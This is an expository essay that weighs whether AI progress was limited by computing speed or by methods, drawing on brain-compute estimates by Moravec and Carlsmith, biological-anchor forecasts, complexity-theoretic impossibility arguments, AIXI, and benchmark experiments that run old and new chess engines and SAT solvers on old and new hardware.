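Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum thought that the main thing machines lacked was knowledge. Feigenbaum had helped create DENDRAL, the program that Lighthill singled out for praise. Lighthill had seen its dependence on human knowledge as a bad sign for AI, but Feigenbaum saw it as a method to follow. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and Lenat argued that a program performs well mainly because of what it knows about its subject, and that in unexpected situations it also needs very broad general knowledge.

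Lenat liked to give the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases. If asked about a rusty old car, it might diagnose measles, because it contains no information that cars can't catch diseases.

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, one statement at a time. He hoped that after some years the system would contain enough to learn the rest by reading. People eventually entered millions of statements, but Cyc never could learn most of what people know by reading widely.

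Language models learned by reading, without the hand-built foundation, and now have much of the general knowledge that Lenat wanted. So he and Feigenbaum were right that older programs badly needed it. But the models got it through enormous amounts of calculation on enormous amounts of text. That weakens the contrast between knowledge and speed, since a machine may lack knowledge partly because it is too slow to learn it. In 1987 machines were too slow to process that much text, and most of it wasn't available in digital form.

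### The view that no computer could do it

Roger Penrose argues, partly from Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, that human thought involves something no computer can compute. If so, no increase in speed would let a computer reproduce it. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also argues that machines cannot have general intelligence, because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that has it.

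One reply to the essay is that brains are physical systems, and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Another relies on universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any function in a very broad class as closely as desired. However, the theorems guarantee only that suitable settings for the network exist, and don't provide a practical way to find them.

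It is hard to tell from either impossibility argument which task a machine should fail at. AI systems have now proved important new theorems. This doesn't refute Penrose's argument about Gödel, but it does show that computers can do a lot of original mathematics without whatever they lack. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments against language models, including some that sound like claims of absolute impossibility, are really doubts about whether a machine could learn the ability from a feasible amount of data. Such doubts are easier to examine, and one group of researchers has tried to turn them into a proof.

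### A theorem about learning from human behavior

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, and make her job as easy as they can. They assume that human thought is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behavior as she has time for, without errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

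She also has a very low target. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviors, and *B_s* is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution *D*, which gives the probabilities of different situations and behaviors. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B_s*] ≥ |*B_s*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

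The fraction |*B_s*|/|*B*| is the chance of picking a human-like behavior at random. The program only has to beat that chance by a small margin, ε(*n*), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some power of *n*. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program may be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than that either.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the problem is intractable all the same. If the work doubled with every added digit, for example, a machine a million times faster could handle situations only 20 digits longer. Faster computers would then be almost useless for the purpose.

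The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets examples that each pair a string of digits with a single digit, 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given standard assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly.

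Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method that works. Ingenia could run it several times on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviors, then test each resulting program on new examples and keep the best one. If that program does noticeably better than chance, the perfect program must exist, and if it doesn't, the digits are almost certainly unpredictable. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist.

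Guerzhoy (2024) disputes the step where the examples change, pointing out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that *D* first stands for human behavior and then, in the proof, for any distribution from which a fast program can generate examples. But Ingenia needs a method that works on human behavior, and such a method could fail completely on the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance, just as a child who can learn any human language from hearing it can't necessarily break codes.

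Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behavior with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs, yet a neural network did it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

If *D* can be any distribution, the theorem is sound, but it only means that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behavior has a lot of structure. Chess players, for example, almost always make legal moves. Sudoku is thought to be intractable in the same sense if the grid can be any size, but people still solve the puzzles in newspapers.

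van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound, because real engineers have worse data and harder goals than Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made her problem easier in some ways but may have made it harder in another, by requiring her method to work on arbitrary data.

Someone could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behavior that is as hard to learn as arbitrary data. One candidate is people's ability to follow algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody could recover the rule from the results. Guerzhoy doubts this would work, because people have little working memory and usually do such things on paper. If the data included the written steps, the algorithm might be easy to learn. Without them, the task might be impossible for an uninteresting reason, as when a learner has to predict messages encoded with a secret key.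 A repaired proof would also have to rule out that some learning method happens to suit human behavior, the way convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image, suit photographs.

Guerzhoy claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that machines can't learn human behavior. He doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn it, but his objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands.

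Language models also make the conclusion hard to believe. Writing is a kind of human behavior, and these models predict the next word of a long text far better than chance, which is all the theorem requires. Van Rooij and colleagues reply to such examples that AI systems look human-like only in lenient tests and make many errors in stricter ones. The errors are real, but a system can make many of them and still do better than chance. No single model can contradict a theorem about what happens as situations get longer without limit, but it can cast doubt on whether the theorem applies to the situations people face.

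Guerzhoy added an argument from evolution in his 2026 paper. If physical processes can't feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then such creatures appeared on Earth through almost impossibly good luck, unless the standard assumptions about intractable problems are wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that no feasible process could create intelligence. It is weaker against the theorem itself, which concerns learning from examples of human behavior, because evolution had no such examples. Evolution also took billions of years and an entire planet, so its success doesn't show that producing intelligence takes little computation.

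### What unlimited computing power could do

In theory, though, a very simple program with unlimited compute would be intelligent, at least by one definition. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an imaginary agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible in surroundings it knows nothing about. At each step it considers every program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It then uses the weighted programs to predict the results of every possible series of actions, and takes the first action of the best series.

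AIXI's definition fits on one line and contains no knowledge about vision, language or chess, so AIXI would have to learn all of that from experience. No computer can run it, even slowly, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever finish.

Hutter also described a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs up to *l* binary digits long and gives each one at most *t* steps per decision. After a very long preparation, each decision takes time on the order of

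*t* × 2^*l*

Hutter proved that this version does at least as well as any other agent within the same limits, provided that there is a reasonably short proof that the other agent doesn't overestimate its own performance.

Under the formula, method and compute can replace each other. Each extra binary digit of program length doubles the work, so a machine a million times faster can handle programs only 20 digits longer. A programmer who already knows 20 digits of the right program saves as much work as a millionfold speedup would. Trying every program of a billion binary digits, the length Turing guessed for the imitation game, would take a number of trials about 300 million decimal digits long.

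AIXI is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no amount of computing power could be enough, if intelligence means success at getting rewards and the world follows rules that a computer could calculate. Even then, computing power can't replace experience, because AIXI has to observe the world before it can predict it. How AIXI weights programs also depends on the programming language used to measure their length, and Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that a poor choice of language can make it behave very badly.

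Modern AI systems contain far more digits than anyone could find by trial. Their training avoids the factor of 2^*l* by calculating, for all the adjustable numbers at once, which small changes would reduce the error. The computation needed for each pass through the examples grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network instead of doubling with every digit. A training run of 10^26 operations, which was very large even in 2025, can produce a model with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. If a computer used the same 10^26 operations for blind search, and could test a program with a single operation, it could try every program of about 86 digits, each containing about as much information as eleven typed characters.

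## Estimates of how much computing the brain does

Nobody has worked out from theory how much calculation it takes to see, talk or plan. A brain does all three, so researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work. If today's computers are much slower than that, slowness becomes a more plausible explanation for their failures. If they are at least that fast, they probably lack something else.

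### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec based his best-known estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood the retina better than most of the brain, and programmers had already written robot vision code that did similar work. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998) gives the steps. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but its output leaves through only a million nerve fibers. Each fiber carries signals about edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina would take

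1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second for the whole brain.

Moravec's earlier estimates were lower. In the early 1970s, he recounted in 2004, he compared estimates of switching in the brain and in computer circuits and got about 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s he instead scaled up an estimate for the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. For his 1998 book he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14. The last tenfold increase came entirely from the new scaling rule, since his figure for the retina stayed at a billion operations a second. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons in the brain, scaling by number of neurons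 would give slightly less than 10^12, so the choice of rule now changes the answer more than a hundredfold.

Moravec defended his choice in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), an online exchange. He argued that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so he expected it to get as much computing as it could from each unit of volume. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a roadmap for simulating brains, doubted that the retina was typical, because it has to be flat and its structure is unusually regular, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Moravec agreed that the retina was atypical, but thought this could make his estimate either too high or too low.

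Sandberg preferred to count signals. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 small columns of neurons with 10^14 links between them, and assumed that each link carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, this is 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the number of signals is a poor measure of how much useful calculation the brain does, since the brain's structure may force it to calculate in a roundabout way. His own first estimate, from the 1970s, had been a count of this kind.

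Moravec also checked his figure against chess. He rated Deep Blue's chess hardware at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times as much computing to win, a third might have seemed plausible too. Another participant in the exchange, the engineer Dan Clemmensen, also cited Deep Blue in support of the programming claim. He guessed that reprogrammable chips costing less than $6,000 could give a desktop computer Deep Blue's power for many other tasks, in which case the hardware for human-level AI already existed. By Moravec's figure, though, that computer would have been about thirty times too slow.

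### Carlsmith's four methods

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a much more detailed estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving. He consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for any mental task a person can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week, but he did not try to find the minimum. He compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge to learn how many would be enough to build one. A better design might need far fewer.

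Carlsmith gave most weight to an estimate of the computing needed to model the signals between brain cells. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other. He thought it most plausible that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which means 10^13 to 10^15 signals pass through synapses each second. If modeling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

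A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires, and the computing this takes depends on how much detail matters. With the simple units that artificial networks use, the whole brain would take about 10^13 FLOP/s. With a standard model that tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane, it would take about 10^17. One research group trained a neural network to imitate a single neuron in fine detail, and using such a network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10^21. Carlsmith thought even 10^17 was probably more than necessary, partly because simpler models had predicted the behavior of real neurons fairly well. He expected the brain's other signaling processes to add little. For example, hormone-like chemicals called neuropeptides act more slowly than ordinary signals and usually on whole groups of cells.

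Carlsmith's second method, like Moravec's, was to find a part of the brain whose work a computer can already do and scale up from there. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), he points out that the retina not only detects edges and movement but also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, though they may use more computing than the task needs. Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex from a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Running it on ten images a second takes only 10^10 FLOP/s. He then had to guess what share of the cortex does comparable work and how much more computing the network would need to match a person, and he called these guesses "very made-up".

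Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one binary digit, which suggests a limit on how much computing the brain does. A computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 digits a second, which would allow about 10^21 FLOP/s if each operation erased eight digits. The limit isn't strict, because in theory a computer can calculate while erasing very little, and nobody knows whether the brain's operations resemble FLOPs. The last method compares how much information brains and computers move internally. Carlsmith reported two such estimates but didn't check them.

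| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Modeling signals between cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Scaling up neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy limit | at most about 10^21 |
| Comparing internal communication | 10^14 or less, or 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

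In Carlsmith's personal judgment, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 is under 10%. He warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures, and that much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start from simple models and ask for evidence that more detail matters, while others start from the full complexity of the cell. Either side would have a better case with a full model of a simple animal. Researchers have had the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

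Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 FLOP/s, from published estimates that it describes as running from 10^15 to 10^17. It treats the number as a unit of measurement and doesn't claim that a computer of that speed would reproduce a mind. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher range, from 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18. It multiplies 86 billion neurons by the fastest possible firing rate, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second, and by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per firing. Real neurons fire at a tiny fraction of that rate. If a computer has to calculate only when a neuron fires, Carlsmith's firing rates reduce the result to about 10^13 to 10^15. The higher figures are right only if the model has to update every neuron every millisecond, whether or not it fires.

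Much higher estimates are usually for copying a particular brain, which a machine may not need to do to match what people can do. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates by Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 for copying a brain at three levels of detail. It also lists an estimate by the engineer Eric Drexler, who compared AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15.

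### One chip and one brain

Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's central estimate of what a brain needs. If Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is right, a single chip had already matched the brain by 2020, when the V100 reached that speed and cost about $10,000. If these figures are right, something other than the raw speed of the hardware must explain AI's remaining failures.

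But a computer also needs enough memory to store its knowledge. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 10^14 bytes, and *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^15. An H100 has 80 billion bytes of memory, so storing the brain's synapses would take 1,250 chips by the lower figure and 12,500 by the higher.

The chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. An H100 fetches about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so to reach its peak speed it has to use each byte about 300 times. A synapse, by contrast, stores its strength where the signal arrives. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammal brains are memory and the connections between chips, not raw processing.

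One simulation of the human cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement, had 68 billion simplified neurons. It ran on Japan's K supercomputer, whose peak speed of 1.13 × 10^16 FLOP/s is about eleven times Carlsmith's central estimate for a whole brain, yet it took 578 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Another simulation, of 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics chips, ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. An AI system doesn't need to copy the brain neuron by neuron, as these projects did, but their results are a good reason not to assume that a computer with enough peak FLOP/s can do a brain's work in real time.

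The brain also uses far less power. It runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 can draw 700 watts, and 1,250 of them would draw 875,000. The difference matters for a robot that runs on a battery. In a data center it mostly affects cost, and at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one H100 costs about seven cents an hour.

Chips compute faster with less precise numbers. The H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers but less than a tenth of that with 64-bit numbers. Low precision seems to be enough to represent what the brain has stored in synapses. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that the synapses they examined in a rat's brain came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is only 4.7 bits of information. The precision needed for timing is less certain. If the brain depends on the exact moment at which each neuron fires, a computer would have to update its model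 more often, which could push the requirement above 10^17 FLOP/s.

### A lifetime of learning

The estimates so far cover only the running of a finished system, but people, like AI models, first have to learn most of what they can do. A person of about 32 has lived for a billion seconds, so by Carlsmith's central estimate their brain has done

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

since birth. This is generous to the brain, because it counts sleep and everything the brain does to keep the body running. The largest AI training runs exceed 10^26 FLOP, at least a hundred times as much.

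This favors the programming claim for abilities that AI systems still lack. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading systems in February 2026 still struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in long tasks. Most adults can do all three. If their brains learned to do so with 10^24 FLOP, then some method needs no more than that, and a model trained with a hundred times as much probably lacks the method or the right experience.

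The argument is only as good as the estimate of the brain's speed:

| Assumed speed of the brain | Calculation in a billion seconds | A training run of 10^26 FLOP is |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 10,000 times larger |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 100 times larger |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | the same size |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 FLOP | 10,000 times smaller |

The comparison holds across the range Carlsmith found most plausible, though only barely at the top of that range. It would reverse if the brain needed 10^21 FLOP/s.

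Someone who thinks computers are too slow can also argue that the brain may be a bigger network than any model. Suppose a model uses 100 billion adjustable numbers for each token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. At two operations per number, writing 50 tokens a second takes 10^13 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the central estimate for the brain. So a model may have had more training than a person and still do much less calculation per second of use. Training a model with 100 trillion adjustable numbers, as many as the brain has synapses, would also take a lot of computing. With 10 trillion tokens, it would take 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per number per token. This argument is serious, but it assumes that one synapse does about as much as one adjustable number, and nobody knows whether it does.

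Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, treated compute as a key bottleneck for AI, as Epoch AI explains. Cotra guessed that machines' methods were about 300 times less efficient than the brain's, give or take a factor of ten. *Open Thread 422* relays an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that she relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argues that these have little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later. If he is right, the figure of 300 doesn't show how much of the gap in 2020 was due to poor methods.

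### Adding evolution to the sum

The strongest reason to distrust the lifetime sum is that evolution has already shaped the wiring of a baby's brain and its ways of learning, while an untrained network has had no such preparation. On this view, a fair comparison has to include the computation that went into evolution.

Cotra's report estimated how much computation nervous systems have done over the course of evolution. All the nervous systems on Earth together might do about 10^25 FLOP/s, and animals have had nervous systems for somewhat more than 10^16 seconds, so the total is about 10^41 FLOP. If machines needed that much computation to match the brain, even a training run of 10^26 FLOP would be a million billion times too small, and today's machines would be far too slow. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives the total as 10^45, apparently by mistake.

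Alexander notes that the estimate treats every animal except the nematode, a tiny worm, as negligible. So nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP took place inside worms, and most of it probably contributed nothing to the design of the human brain. Evolution also searched far more wastefully than network training does, because an animal's death gives little information about which of its genes were at fault. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec counted evolution's attempts instead of its calculations. He estimated that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", including the failures, and thought engineers had already made much of the same progress.

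The figure could also be too low. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, a forum post, objects that it leaves out the computing needed to simulate the animals' environment. A reply suggests that the environment could be fairly simple, with the AI playing easy games for an enormously long time. And if evolution was lucky to produce human intelligence, a second attempt might take much longer.

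Existing AI systems are better evidence than any of these adjustments. They have learned to write, translate and prove theorems with about 10^26 FLOP, a million-billionth of the 10^41 estimated for evolution, so those abilities don't require repeating evolution. However, the systems learned from text that people wrote, which gave them some of the benefits of evolution without repeating it. The evolution estimate is therefore more relevant to abilities that leave little trace in text, such as handling objects.

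Evolution also had to pass on its results through the genome, which in humans has about three billion letters, equivalent to six billion binary digits, or 750 million bytes. Much of that describes the rest of the body. Whatever evolution built into the newborn brain is therefore small by the standards of modern software, and not far from the billion digits that Turing guessed a machine would need to play the imitation game. A short program can still be very hard to find, as the calculations about blind search showed. So one can accept that evolution's contribution was essential and still think that machines lack a fairly short method.

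### What a child hears and what a model reads

People also learn language from far less text or speech than language models do. A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a generous figure for many families, has heard about 150 million by age 20. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 75,000 times as many.

People may need so few words because children learn from much more than words, but sight can't be the main reason, since children who are born blind still learn to talk and reason well. The two optic nerves have about two million fibers between them. If each carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, somewhat more than all the text in Llama 3's training, though most of what the eyes see is repetitive.

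The genome is also too small to store fifteen trillion tokens of text, which take up about 60 trillion bytes, or 80,000 times the size of the genome. Evolution could have provided good learning habits, such as paying attention to faces and voices, but not the contents of that text.

The gap in data is better evidence for the programming claim than the gap in compute, because it doesn't depend on how many FLOP/s the brain does. People learn language from a few hundred million words at most, so some method can do it. If a method could train a network of 100 trillion adjustable numbers on 150 million words, about 200 million tokens, it would take about 10^23 FLOP by the same rule of six operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. This estimate leaves out sight, touch and whatever else a child learns from, and the unknown method might need more operations for each word. But if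 the estimate is roughly right, the hardware for learning language as a child does has existed for years.

### Applying the estimates to old and new machines

The same figures make it much more plausible that computers were too slow in 1976. If one instruction counts as one operation, a 1 MIPS computer would have needed about 32 billion years to do the 10^24 operations of the lifetime sum, more than twice the age of the universe. With the table's lowest estimate of the brain's speed, it would still have needed more than 300 million years.

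McCarthy could still be right that a clever enough program would have run on such a machine. But by Carlsmith's central estimate, the laboratory computers of the day were a billion times slower than the brain, so the program would have had to use far less computation than the brain, even for tasks the brain does efficiently.

The rise of language models also fits these estimates fairly well. GPT-3's training took about a tenth of the computing in the lifetime sum, and systems that could write fluently on almost any subject appeared at about that scale. However, methods and data had also improved. Cotra's forecast for human-level AI centered on the 2050s, and Alexander argues that its main error was to underestimate how fast methods would improve. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency tripled each year.

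Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, defends Cotra's approach in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. It is sensible to treat the brain estimates as bounds too. They make it hard to believe that the machines of 1976 were fast enough to learn as people do, and fairly hard to believe that raw speed is the main thing missing from a system trained with 10^26 FLOP. But no estimate of the brain's speed can show that a program exists that would do the brain's work on a given computer, or that anyone could find it, because showing this requires writing the program and running it.

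## Experiments that run new programs on old machines and old programs on new ones

For a few narrow tasks, people have written much better programs and run them on old computers, or on new computers slowed to the speed of old ones. Some have also run old programs on new computers for comparison. The first example is chess, because McCarthy made a prediction about it.

### A modern chess program at 1990s speeds

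McCarthy expected that better understanding would produce chess programs that play as well as people while calculating far less. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke tested how slow a computer could be and still play at Garry Kasparov's level, given a good enough program. A hardware overhang exists when current machines could do far more if better methods were known. Hippke took Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, and slowed it down by limiting how many positions it could examine. He ran about 10,000 matches between the full program, slower versions of it and a series of older programs. He then used published benchmarks to work out what computer speed each version corresponded to.

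On a fast PC of 2019, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor reached 70 MIPS in 1994. By this estimate, a desktop computer of 1994 could have played as well as the world champion, three years before IBM beat him with a supercomputer containing 480 special chess chips.

By Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS, Deep Blue's chess hardware had about 44,000 times the speed that Stockfish needed. That comparison is loose because Deep Blue's chips did nothing but chess, but counting positions also shows a large gap. Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. Stockfish 8 needs only about 100,000 to play at Kasparov's level, going by the figures in Hippke's follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021).

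In the follow-up, Hippke measured computers by how many positions per second Stockfish examined on them, which he thought more reliable than MIPS. This moved the date at which a PC could have matched Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. The PC programs of the time didn't reach that level until about 2006, so the better program made up for roughly ten years of hardware progress. Hippke warned that the speeds he assigned to each year could be wrong by a factor of a few.

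The slowed program's ratings come from games between programs, and it never played Kasparov or any other person. The slowed versions also kept a modern amount of memory, though Hippke later found that memory changes the rating by only a few points. In the follow-up, Stockfish played only against itself, which probably made the slow versions look worse than they were, because games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate the differences between them.

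The advantage of the better program shrinks on very slow machines. Hippke halved the number of positions again and again and recorded the rating each time. Some of the results were:

| Positions examined per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 17,000 | 2439 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last one by 335. This is evidence against McCarthy's opinion that the computers of about 1977 were fast enough. A laboratory computer of 1 MIPS was 68 times slower than the one Stockfish needed to match Kasparov, so Stockfish could examine only about 1,500 positions per move on it. That is fewer than in the bottom row of the table, where Stockfish is already weaker than a good club player. Hippke thinks rewriting Stockfish for old hardware might make it a few times faster, but even a threefold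 speedup would only raise its rating to about 1900. Someone could write a quite different program that does better, since nobody now tries to write strong programs for such slow machines.

McCarthy was right that a program could reach the top human level with far less calculation than Deep Blue used. It is less clear that understanding made the difference. Stockfish still examines vastly more positions than any person does, and its developers improve it largely by trial and error, making a change and then running thousands of fast games to see if the new version wins more often. At a minute per game, a modern PC gets through a thousand games in about 17 hours. A 486 is about 1,400 times slower and would need almost three years. A programmer in 1994 could have tested changes with shallower searches or borrowed more computers, but a 486 desktop would have been very poor for developing Stockfish,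 even though it could run the program.

Programs that learn to judge positions do somewhat worse on slow machines. According to Hippke, Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, reaches a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a processor from the mid-1990s, while Stockfish 8 reaches the same rating with about half the compute. That rating is still well above Kasparov's. But the network had to be trained on modern computers, and some of the larger networks would not run on an old machine at all.

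### An old chess program on a faster machine

Hippke ran the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). He first matched Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, running on a modern computer, against a recent version of Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. We can't tell from this result how much the faster machine helped Rebel, because a program that loses every game could be slightly or hopelessly too weak.

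He then compared two programs closer in age, the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older one needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over those eight years, good PC processors became about eight times faster at running the program. When Hippke gave the 2013 version eight times the compute, it gained 189 rating points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on a rating list that includes many programs, and 631 points when versions of Stockfish played only each other. So faster hardware closed 50% or 30% of the gap, depending on the rating method, and Hippke credited the rest to better methods.

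Counting in doublings gives a similar answer. An eightfold increase in speed is three doublings, and a method equivalent to 32 times the compute is five doublings, so hardware accounts for three of the eight doublings, or 38%.

These games lasted 30 seconds or less per side. Hippke assumed that longer games would give about the same result, but his table suggests otherwise. Stockfish 8 gained only 62 points when it searched eight times as many positions per move, up from 2.2 million. So in slow games on modern computers, the extra hardware probably adds fewer points and better methods account for more of the improvement.

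Either faster hardware or better software could have enabled a computer to beat the world chess champion. IBM did it in 1997 with a supercomputer, Deep Blue, before Stockfish existed. Neither the failures of earlier chess computers nor Deep Blue's victory shows that more speed was necessary.

### Old and new logic solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new SAT solvers on both new computers and real old ones. A SAT solver is given a list of logical conditions and must find out whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables satisfies them all. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, among other things. A problem with 100 variables has about 10^30 possible assignments, which is too many to try one by one.

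Fichte and colleagues ran three old solvers, from 2003, and three new ones, from 2016 to 2019, on two computers. The old computer was a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one was a server with 2.6 GHz Intel processors, bought in 2019. Every solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. On the old computer, the best old solver solved 43 problems and the best new solver solved 105. On the new computer, the best old solver also solved 105, and the best new solver solved 188.

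Changing only the machine therefore adds 62 problems, and so does changing only the solver. Changing both adds 145, which is 21 more than the two separate gains together, so no single split of the credit is right. But the size of this extra gain, and even its direction, depends on how one counts:

| What is counted | Both old | New machine only | New solver only | Both new | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain |
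|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single solver | 43 | 105 | 105 | 188 | 124 | 145 |
| Average of three solvers | 41 | 91 | 92 | 186 | about 100 | 145 |
| Problems solved by at least one of the three | 53 | 134 | 124 | 198 | 152 | 145 |

In the last row, the joint gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, probably because the new solvers on the new machine solved 198 of the 200 problems, which left little room for a larger gain. The old solvers on the new machine also did slightly better in that row than the new solvers on the old one, solving 134 problems against 124, because they are good at different problems.

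The results also changed a lot between versions of the study. In the first version, Fichte and colleagues got 73, 93, 106 and 195 for the best single solver in each combination. Changing both hardware and solvers therefore gained 122, more than twice the 53 gained by adding the effects of changing each alone. The 73 came from a solver called Grasp, which they later dropped because of a bug in how it read its input. They also began to check answers, and left out several other old solvers that gave wrong ones. They concluded that better methods had mattered at least as much as better hardware. That seems fair for this set of problems, which they had chosen to be within reach of old solvers and still interesting for new ones. Much easier or much harder problems might have favored either methods or hardware.

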